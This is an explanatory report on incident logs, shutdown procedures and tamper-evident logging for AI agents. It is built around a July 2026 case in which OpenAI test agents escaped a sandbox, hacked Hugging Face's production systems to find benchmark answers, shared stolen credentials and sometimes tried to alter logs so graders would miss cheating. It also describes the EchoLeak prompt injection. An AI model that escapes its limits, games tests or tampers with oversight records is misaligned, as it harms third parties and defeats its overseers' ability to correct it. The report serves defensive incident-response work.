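# Audit logs and pre-committed procedures for AI incident response and emergency shutdown

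## What incident logs and pre-committed procedures are for

An audit log is a record of events that a computer system writes automatically as they happen, and that its operator keeps so that other people can check it later. A pre-committed procedure is a set of rules, steps and forms that an organisation settles in advance, covering who may stop a system, on what grounds and how, and whom to inform. AI developers prepare both for incidents in which one of their systems does harm or escapes its limits. The developer then has to decide quickly whether to stop the system, make the stop work, and afterwards show what happened to people who may have little reason to take its word.

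OpenAI faced that moment in July 2026. It was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, meaning language models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Most of them used an unreleased research model, and the others used GPT-5.6 Sol. On 8 July agents reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about the agents since late June, but the company did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July. It went public the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives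 us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the first public accounts, a 23-page report from Hugging Face and a few lines from OpenAI. OpenAI published its full report in August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour separately.

### What counts as an incident

The general vocabulary comes from computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known as SP 800-61, revision 3. It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability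 of information or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law, security policy or acceptable-use rules. Damage need not have happened yet. On a plain reading, the July agents had caused an incident once they got past OpenAI's network controls, days before they touched Hugging Face.

Definitions written for AI are less settled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them and finds that they differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if it leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also requires actual harm. The public AI Incident Database includes near misses as well. California's SB 53 falls between these approaches.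 Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or catastrophe, but one kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A response team needs a definition of "AI incident" that covers any event where an AI system causes harm or gets past its limits. If the definition required harm, an event would count as an incident too late to help someone decide whether to stop the system. Between 8 and 10 July, when a stop would have done the most good, the agents were on the internet but, as far as OpenAI's account shows, had not yet compromised Hugging Face's servers.

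It is also hard to say where one incident ends and the next begins, a problem Sidhu and colleagues list as open. For example, OpenAI's chronology of the July case starts on 20 April, with the first file that agents wrote to a shared internal service.

### The phases of a response

NIST's previous guidance, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident work that fed back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues dropped this cycle, explaining that it suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and usually over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. In their scheme, three functions (Govern, Identify, Protect) cover preparation, three more (Detect, Respond, Recover) cover the response itself, and improvement runs alongside all six.

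They also tell organisations to use whichever model suits them best. For AI developers, it helps to separate the decision about whether to stop from the rest of "Respond", because that decision is the contested part. The five phases are then detection, decision, containment, recovery and review.

Detection begins with monitoring, which produces far more alerts than people can read. Software filters them, staff compare what remains with written criteria, and someone declares an incident. Automatic monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. NIST therefore recommends a channel through which outsiders can report problems, such as an attack on their systems from one of the organisation's machines.

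In the decision phase, the team estimates severity, sets priorities and picks a strategy. Nelson and colleagues call evaluating risk and setting priorities "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process. Security teams sometimes deliberately let an intruder continue under observation to learn more about the intrusion, but the intruder may meanwhile reach other systems. Researchers who want to understand an AI agent's behaviour would presumably be tempted to let it keep running for the same reason.

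Containment keeps an incident from spreading, for example by cutting network access or revoking credentials. Eradication then removes malicious files, hijacked accounts, and the weaknesses that let the intruder in. The guidance suggests deciding how long each containment measure should last, since an emergency workaround may have to be removed within hours, while another measure can stay for two weeks or permanently.

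During recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, then confirm that they work normally. Staff then review the incident to find the root cause and why earlier checks missed it. Responders can share lessons before a final meeting. If they learn on the first day that a monitor can't detect something, they should tell the people who run the other monitors that day.

### The range of stops

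Stopping an AI system can mean many things short of switching it off. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, the idea of preparing a range of stops goes back to *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They had found very little public work on what a developer should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They adapted cybersecurity practice into five classes of measures, taking much of the list from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues on deployment controls.

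| Class | What the developer limits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Who has access | Blocking individuals or groups; keeping access only for an approved list |
| Frequency limits | How much use | Caps on prompts, function calls, users or applications |
| Capability limits | What the model can do | Output filters; a shorter context window; less autonomy |
| Use-case limits | What it is for | A ban on high-stakes applications; no access to outside tools |
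| Shutdown | Whether it is available at all | Withdrawal from the market; powering off; deletion; a moratorium until independent review |

Three further terms overlap with these classes. A pause is a temporary halt of training, evaluation or use that leaves the system intact. A rollback replaces a model or configuration with an earlier version. An emergency shutdown ends all running copies and blocks new ones. O'Brien and colleagues have no separate class for pauses or rollbacks. They treat a pause as a temporary shutdown, and a rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise have nothing to use. They also note that the earlier version may have the same fault, so a withdrawal may have to include previous versions too.

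Graded responses are useful because a full shutdown breaks the applications that customers have built on the model, which in some industries could cause deaths. A developer whose only option is a full shutdown will hesitate to use it, whereas one with milder options can use them early and on weaker evidence.

Partial measures can also waste time. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional scenarios, a model starts giving strange answers between one and two in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users, who keep getting strange answers. The security team doesn't realize until about five o'clock that something has hijacked the requests, and then it shuts the model down entirely. The scenario isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it realistically shows how a partial measure can contain a problem without ending it.

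All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say their framework does not work for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the developer has released, since anyone can run a copy. The developer also cannot control access to a stolen copy.

The July incident exposed another gap, because *Deployment corrections* deals with models that customers reach through an interface, and the research model at the centre of the incident had no customers. OpenAI had to stop evaluations, training and internal use instead, so developers need ways to stop models in their own laboratories as well as in their products. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House after the incident, on 23 July 2026. The bill would require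 large developers to be technically able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models.

### Why the decisions come first

The obvious reason to commit to procedures in advance is speed. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. The July agents were slower, but still fast compared with how long a committee takes to act. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, between a Saturday afternoon and the early hours of Sunday, UTC.

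A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue, may breach contracts, and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, but, as O'Brien and colleagues note, hardly anyone depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of thousands of other products. Writing the rule for a stop in advance lets people decide which losses they would accept before they face them. It also gives lawyers time to add exceptions to service contracts that would otherwise put the company under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The rule helps less if the executives who wrote it can waive it during an incident, because they still face the same commercial pressure. For that reason, O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers (conditions fixed in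 advance that set off a stop), penalties or legal duties.

Pre-committed procedures also establish who has the authority to act. Under NIST's guidance, the incident response policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. In the five o'clock scenario, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the team lead can act only because the playbook allows it. After July, OpenAI announced that it would clarify its decision rights for such incidents, including who may pause or terminate activity and who approves a restart, which suggests that its existing plan had left some of this unclear.

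A serious objection to pre-committed procedures is that they cannot cover events nobody has imagined. Nelson and colleagues concede that detailed procedures for every situation are impossible, and OpenAI found that its agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. As a partial answer, O'Brien and colleagues suggest training staff on generic severity thresholds, temporary measures to apply during an investigation, and whom to call. They also want people to be able to order a stop when no threshold has been met. With this preparation, a team facing a strange event does not have to argue about who is in charge. The opposite risk remains, that sensitive triggers produce so many false alarms that staff stop believing them.

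### Why the records must already exist

A company can improvise a decision, though badly, but it cannot later record what it failed to log during an incident. It must then infer what is missing from the log using memory and leftover traces, and the inference will be weakest where the event was most unusual.

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of context that investigators need. Technical context covers how users interacted with the system, what the agents did, and changes in their tasks or permissions. Organisational context covers design changes after release, documented safeguards, and the routes for approval and escalation. Organisational context is easy to neglect, and without it nobody can tell later whether a safeguard failed or someone had approved its removal. Logging also has drawbacks, chiefly that it reduces the privacy of users whose conversations are recorded.

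Records helped OpenAI make the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Neither company could have established the connection so firmly from its own records alone.

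### What changes with AI agents

Incident response was developed to deal with human intruders and faulty programs. One difference with agents is that many copies run at once, each on its own task. In July, agents shared what they found through a message board they had improvised inside a shared software service. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others. A single agent's transcript (the log of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs) therefore records only part of the incident. Ending a single run does not end the incident either. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

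Agents also act on systems that their developer does not own. In July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI could stop its agents, but stopping them could not undo these actions, and Hugging Face held much of the evidence.

Nobody specified the agents' behaviour, whereas a bug in ordinary software can usually be traced to code that somebody wrote. OpenAI had asked its agents to write exploits for given vulnerabilities inside the sandbox, and concluded that they went looking for the answers elsewhere. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. A list of known faults would not have included searching another company's servers for the solutions, so triggers for agents probably have to refer to boundaries, such as any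 unapproved contact with the internet, more than to particular misdeeds.

Finally, an agent may be able to access the record of its own conduct. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that automatic graders would not notice cheating. It reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that there was little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is the company's account of its own models and covers only the attempts it noticed. A successful alteration would be the hardest kind to find, unless the log is stored where the agent cannot write to it or is built so that any later change can be detected.

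## What an AI system's log has to record

Protecting a log from alteration is useful only if the log contains the facts investigators will need. For a simple chatbot, recording the question and the answer may be enough. But an incident with an agent unfolds over a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory look-ups, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out. Harm may arise from the way components combine, even when each one works as intended.

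### One action, from prompt to effect

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and similar systems respond to an event, such as a user's message or a scheduled alarm. The agent's scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the model, collects the conversation so far, relevant notes from long-term memory and descriptions of the available tools. It adds these to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and passes everything to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and passes the longer list back to the model for its next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the number of steps reaches a limit.

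Everything that enters or leaves the model passes through the scaffold, so the scaffold is the natural place to write the log. A log written by the model would lack whatever the model overlooked or misreported.

Suppose an engineer asks a planning agent to clear out old test accounts before a demonstration on Monday. The planning agent hands the job to a database agent. The database agent finds a note in its memory that the test accounts are on a server called db-7, and deletes every account there that nobody has used since 1 June. But db-7 stopped being the test server three weeks ago. It now serves paying customers, and 3,112 of them lose their accounts.

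An investigator would first want to know which model was running. The log should identify it by its checkpoint, a particular saved version of the weights, because developers often update a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, because several changes had each looked beneficial separately and may have caused the problem in combination. To trace such a fault, investigators need the checkpoint and a change log that lists what went into it. Ezell and colleagues also want the log to include the run's settings, such as the random seed and the temperature (how much chance enters into the model's choice of words), so that investigators can try to repeat the step.

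The log should record the version of the system prompt, which can change faster than the model. In May 2025, a modification to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who had only the model's name and the users' questions might well have looked for the fault in the training data. The log should also record the scaffold's version. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffold passes on only some of the error messages, and without the scaffold's own logs this will look like a mistake by the model. For OpenClaw and similar agents, recording a version number at launch isn't enough, because they can install third-party add-ons or modify their own code while in use. The log should therefore record a fingerprint of the running configuration at launch and after every change.

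In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, trusted and untrusted text went into the same model input. A sentence from a stranger's email can appear next to the user's own request, so the log has to record where each passage came from. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed this after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway. The two faults would need different repairs, and an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning text to determine which one occurred.

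Reasoning text is often the quickest way to find out what went wrong. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning text included a plan to cheat by skipping the software tests. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind a model's output, and that training which penalises suspicious reasoning can lead a model to hide its behaviour. The text is reliable only as a record of what the model wrote, so investigators have to check it against what the agent did.

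For each tool call, the log must record the tool's version, the exact parameters and the full response. It should also list the tools the agent could have used, since Pustozerova and colleagues warn that tool use in an incident may differ greatly from what the designers planned. The log should include refused attempts too, because a log of only successful calls would not distinguish an agent that got into a forbidden server on its fortieth try from one that entered by accident.

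A response of "success" only means that the database accepted the command. To learn what the command did, investigators need a record of the affected system's state before and after the call, in terms they can interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web page. A logged click on a region of the screen is of little use unless the log also shows that the region was the "approve" button.

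An account name does not establish who acted, because an agent may have its own account or borrow its user's. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record whether the agent got access from the user, from the developer, or by creating an account itself. The credentials that agents shared in July would be another route. Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens among the things to document. Storing the tokens themselves would give working credentials to anyone who can read the log, so a fingerprint of each token is safer and still lets investigators match it. The log should also show which rule permitted the action and whether a person approved it. Otherwise nobody can compare the freedom the designers intended the agent to have with the freedom it had in practice.

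Memory is probably the hardest part to log well, because the cause and the harm may occur in different runs, weeks apart. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the version number of whatever the agent reads, or its full contents if the agent can change it, and every change the agent makes. In the example, an agent wrote the note about db-7 on 1 August, when it was correct. Staff gave the server to customers on 20 August, and nobody corrected the note. Investigators could work this out only by combining the log of the 1 August run with the company's change records.

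The wording of a task may change when one agent hands it to another, so the log needs to record every handoff back to the person who started the task, including the text passed each time. This record covers only delegation that goes through the scaffold. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, for instance by calling a copy of itself through an API. A log of the official messages between agents would also have missed the improvised message board in the July incident, but complete tool-call records should show every time an agent wrote to it.

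### A sample record

The record of the deletion might look like this. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record and run | Record 418 of run 7c1e | Which actions belong together, and whether any are missing |
| Time | 11 September 2026, 09:12:31.204 to 09:12:33.870 UTC | What happened first, here and on other systems |
| Agent | db-agent-03 | Which of many identical copies acted |
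| Model | Model M, checkpoint of 28 August; temperature 0.2; seed 5519 | Whether the fault arrived with a model update |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text on file | Whether the standing instructions encouraged or forbade the action |
| Scaffold | Version 5.3.1, code fingerprint 90af; no messages dropped | Whether the software withheld something the model needed |
| Task | "Delete accounts unused since 1 June on the test server" | What job the agent received |
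| Other input, with origin | Memory note 192, "test accounts are on db-7", written 1 August in run 31b0 | Which source misled the agent |
| Reasoning text | "Note 192 gives db-7 as the test server. Delete there." | Whether the agent had noticed a reason to stop |
| Tools available | Database read, database write, ticket system | Whether it had a safer option, or more power than the job needed |
| Tool call | Database write, version 2.4: on db-7, delete accounts with last login before 1 June 2026 | What exactly the agent did |
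| Permission | Rule 9 allows it; no human approval required or given | Whether a safeguard failed or nobody had set one |
| Identity | Service account svc-db, for engineer 5521; token fingerprint e41c, issued by the company | Whose authority the agent used and how it got it |
| Monitor | Check for destructive commands, version 3: score 0.31, alert at 0.80 | Whether a monitor missed the action or misjudged it |
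| Tool result | Success; 3,112 rows deleted | What the agent could know about its own action |
| Effect | Accounts on db-7: 48,920 before, 45,808 after; backup 0911-A | What changed, and whether staff can reverse it |
| Memory written | Note 207, "old test accounts removed from db-7" | Which later runs may build on the error |
| Delegation | Engineer 5521, planning agent, db-agent-03; texts of both hand-overs on file | Where in the chain the mistake entered |
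| Link | Hash of record 417 | Whether someone changed the log afterwards |

Several of these entries stay the same through a run. The scaffold can write them once at the start and refer back to them, as long as it makes a new entry whenever one changes.

### How much space the records take

The storage a log needs is the number of agents × actions per agent per day × bytes per action × days of retention. For example, 1,000 agents that each perform 2,000 actions a day, in ten runs of 200 steps, produce 2 million records a day. The sizes in the table are assumptions, except for 64 KB, which *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) recommends as the upper limit for one record in a proposed logging format.

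| What each record holds | Size | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, identity, tool and outcome only | 2 KB | 4 GB | 0.7 TB |
| All new text in the step | 20 KB | 40 GB | 7.2 TB |
| Sharif's recommended maximum | 64 KB | 128 GB | 23 TB |
| New text and one screenshot | 520 KB | 1 TB | 187 TB |
| The model's whole input, every time | 2 MB on average | 4 TB | 724 TB |

The figure in the last row is so large because the model rereads the entire list of messages at each step. If every step adds *b* bytes and a run has *n* steps, storing only the new text takes *nb* bytes, while storing the whole input each time takes *b*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or *bn*(*n* + 1)/2. At 20 KB per step, a 200-step run takes 402 MB instead of 4 MB.

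Investigators can rebuild the whole input from the new text alone, as long as the scaffold never shortens the list of messages. In long runs, the scaffold may have to summarise or drop old messages to stay within the model's input limit. The log then needs to record each change, or investigators will assume that the model could still see an instruction that the scaffold had already removed.

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 7.2 TB costs $144 a month and storing 724 TB costs about $14,500. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to delete text logs early. Storing screenshots, searching the logs and securing them cost more, and Pustozerova and colleagues list efficient collection and storage among the unsolved problems.

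### Four proposals for what to log

In 2024, Chan and colleagues made an early case for what they called visibility, meaning information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They assessed logs as one of three measures, alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. Their concern was oversight of agents generally, including those an organisation uses only internally. They also pointed out that the evidence is spread across different parties. The company that runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only the traffic with that tool.

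In Ezell and colleagues' framework, an incident may stem from the system (such as its training data or scaffold), from the context (such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page), or from errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides and acts. They matched each kind of information to the causes it helps to identify. User prompts and outside information help identify only contextual causes, while reasoning text, the model's actions, and metadata such as timestamps help identify all three kinds. A company that drops a field can therefore see which explanations it can no longer test. The framework has had little testing; the paper applies it to EchoLeak, but most of the necessary information was missing.

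Two editors and 23 contributing experts produced the list by Pustozerova and colleagues. It covers security incidents, in which someone attacks the agent, although they note that their description of an agent could also apply to cases like OpenAI's in July. Compared with Ezell and colleagues, they add reads and writes to memory, the chain of delegation with its trust boundaries, and the structure of multi-agent systems with all their internal messages. These additions matter outside security too, as in the case of the deleted accounts, where the cause was in a memory note. But the list is based on expert opinion, and it doesn't specify which fields should be compulsory or for how long before and after an incident a company needs records.

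Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is the only one of the four that a programmer could implement as written. It requires eleven fields in every record, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, and a hash that links the record to the one before. The log must show the gap left by a crash, so the agent inserts an error record when it resumes, and monitoring software should close any run that ended without a final entry. An agent that splits into parallel paths must give each path its own session and identify that session in the parent's record.

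The format is less useful for explaining an incident. The model's name is optional, and none of the seven types of action covers a write to memory. Above all, Sharif forbids raw inputs, outputs and tool parameters in the records and allows only their hashes. For the deletion on db-7, investigators would find that the agent called a database tool at 09:12 and that the call succeeded, but they could not read the command. A company may keep the raw data in a separate system, linked by record number, but the draft does not require this. The hashes can confirm that a surviving copy of the command is genuine, but they are little help if no copy survives.

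*Agent Audit Trail* is an individual draft, so it is not an adopted standard either. Its author submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. No IETF group had taken it up, and the "Standards Track" label on its first page reflects the author's intention. The draft was due to expire on 29 September 2026 unless he renewed it, and it carries the IETF's usual warning to cite drafts only as work in progress.

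### What the law and the standards require

The EU AI Act has the most explicit legal duty to keep logs, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. Article 12 requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that are under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that these articles don't prescribe particular fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

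The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, which Sharif's draft still says start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Even if the logging articles had been in force, on a plain reading they would have done little about an unreleased model like the one in the July incident.

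Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

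Neither text was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, was a final draft, and the StandICT.eu catalogue of standards still listed it as one in September. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for its own edition, which suggests that DIN expects publication this year but doesn't confirm it. The European text is further behind. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose first part is prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Its publication is forecast for 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first postponed duties apply.

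The European draft has two useful ideas for anyone designing a log now. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a backup that failed to run would need an entry. It also requires the provider to keep logs where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. However, the draft's aim is narrower than a full investigation. It uses "traceability" to mean being able to reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The database agent might pass that check even if it had deleted the wrong accounts.

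### How long to keep the logs

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that it can run out before anyone recognises an attack planted in small steps. Other harms also take time to emerge. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens and hires job candidates, whose bias might become apparent only when someone compares its use across many companies. Sharif recommends keeping logs for twelve months for high-risk systems, to allow for audits and investigations.

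In the July incident, OpenAI's chronology starts on 20 April, 91 days before the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. A log kept for six months would have covered the whole period, but under a 30-day rule the records from April and May would have been gone.

When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The companies have good reasons for such limits. An agent's log may contain its user's emails, files, purchases and passwords, and a year of such logs would attract thieves. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. A company that has promised to delete data also can't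 secretly keep it in case of an incident.

One possible response is to redact the logs by removing names and other sensitive details. This works badly when done before storage, because nobody yet knows which details will matter. For example, a filter that strips the text of emails would have removed the hidden instructions in EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest using redacted logs in incident reports, while the developer keeps the complete logs for investigators who request them.

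Hashing protects privacy but loses more information, since only someone with another copy can still read the content. The protection is also not always effective, because someone who holds the hash of a phone number can recover the number by hashing every possible one. Sharif accepts that hashed records may still contain personal data. When a person asks for erasure, Sharif's format replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's number, its time and the reason for the deletion, so investigators would still know that a record had existed.

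Tiered access and retention seem a better compromise. A company can let some people read full transcripts and give only the metadata to those who need nothing more. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public reports, attempts to reproduce an incident, and courts. With the figures used above, keeping full text for 180 days and metadata for two years takes about 10 TB, compared with 29 TB for keeping everything for two years. Ezell and colleagues would add longer retention for risky settings, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

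A legal hold suspends routine deletion of particular records when a company expects an investigation or a lawsuit. It is cheap and intrudes only on the people whose records are involved, but it can't recover records that have already been deleted. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days and ordered a hold on 20 July, it would have kept nothing from before 20 June. A hold at the first alerts, in late June, would have preserved logs from late May onward. Companies would therefore do well to start a hold automatically after any serious alert and lift it if the alert proves harmless.

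The privacy objection mostly concerns customers. It is much weaker for training runs, evaluations and other internal work, where the developer has not promised to delete anything. Developers could keep complete logs of this work for a year or more, and the July incident suggests that they should. These logs may still contain outsiders' data, such as Hugging Face's private code, so access to the transcripts may need to be restricted.

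Customers with zero-retention agreements are the hardest case, because a thorough investigation may be impossible if one of their agents causes harm. Ezell and colleagues propose strict criteria for who can have such an agreement, which could reduce misuse but would not help explain an accident. Developers could also exempt metadata from these agreements, so that they would still know which agent used which tool, when, and under whose authority.

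## Proving that a log is unaltered and when it was written

Complete logs may still fail to convince anyone, because the company that kept them could have edited them. An intruder hiding their activity could also have done so, as could an engineer who had switched off a safeguard or, when the log concerns an AI agent, the agent itself. Some storage systems prevent changes to a record once it is written, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the storage. Tamper-evident logging reduces the need for trust because other people can repeat a calculation that detects later changes, deletions or reordering. It can't stop anyone from destroying a log, so a company still needs copies in other places.

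### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash is 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry together with the previous hash:

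hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀.

Suppose the agent that deleted 3,112 customer accounts on db-7 left three log entries, and an engineer later changes the second to make the damage look smaller. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Text after the change | Hash that a checker computes |
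|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads note 192 | 5c1e | Same | 5c1e |
| 2 | Agent deletes 3,112 accounts on db-7 | 90b2 | Agent deletes 12 accounts on db-7 | 1fa8 |
| 3 | Agent writes note 207 | e47d | Same | 77c3 |

The checker starts from h₀ and recomputes each hash. The first matches the stored value and the second doesn't, so something changed at entry 2. The engineer could replace the stored 90b2 with 1fa8, but then entry 3 would fail, because its stored hash depends on 90b2. Deleting or swapping entries breaks the chain in the same way.

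The check works only if everyone turns an entry into exactly the same bytes. If two programs list the same fields in a different order, or one writes 2.50 and the other 2.5, the hashes will differ even though nobody tampered with the entry. Sharif's draft therefore prescribes one standard form of JSON, the text format of its records. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) think JSON leaves too much room for error in numbers and special characters, so the prototype logger for agents they describe in *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a binary format instead.

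The engineer could instead recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end, which requires no secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype took about 48 microseconds to record and chain one entry on a single Apple computer. The 1,000 agents in the earlier storage example produce 2 million records a day, which an insider could rebuild at that speed in about 96 seconds. The rebuilt log would pass every check. A hash chain therefore protects a log only if someone keeps a later hash where the insider can't change it, or if writing valid entries requires a secret that the insider lacks.

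### Signatures and short-lived keys

The private key used for digital signatures is such a secret. The logger signs each entry with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. In Sharif's draft, signatures are optional and the agent signs with its own key. Signing prevents the people who run the storage from rewriting the log unnoticed. But an agent that can use the key can also sign false records, so it would be safer to give the key to the scaffold or to a separate logging service.

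An intruder who takes over the logging machine will find the key there and can alter the whole history and sign it again. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that prevents this by changing the key after every entry. In outline, the logger and a trusted second machine start with the same secret key, k₁. The logger uses k₁ to compute an authentication code for the first entry, derives a new key, k₂ = H(k₁), where H is a hash function, and erases k₁. It does the same with each later entry and key. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds k₁₀₀₁ and can forge entries from then on, but can't work out the keys for the first 1,000 because H can't feasibly be reversed. The trusted machine still has k₁ and can use it to check the log. The method also encrypts the entries, so the intruder can't read the old ones.

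Schneier and Kelsey claim this protection only for entries from before the takeover. It fails if the machine doesn't erase its old keys, or if a forgotten backup of its memory still contains them. Whoever holds k₁ can also forge the entire log, since writing and checking use the same keys. Later schemes use signatures, so that outsiders can check a log without being able to forge it. A company that controls its own logger from the start can still forge the log under any of these schemes, because it can keep a copy of every old key. To prevent that, someone outside the company has to hold part of the evidence.

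### Merkle trees for large logs

Outsiders rarely want a company's entire log, which the company is usually reluctant to share. But to check an early entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute the chain through every later entry, and so needs data about all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. The logger hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, called the root, which depends on every entry.

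Take a log of eight entries, and write h₃₄ for the hash of h₃ and h₄ joined together. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor then computes:

- h₃ from the entry itself
- h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, entry 3 is the one the company originally logged. The auditor can check this without seeing any of the other seven entries.

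The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and doubling the log adds one level. A log of about one million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) has 20 levels, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

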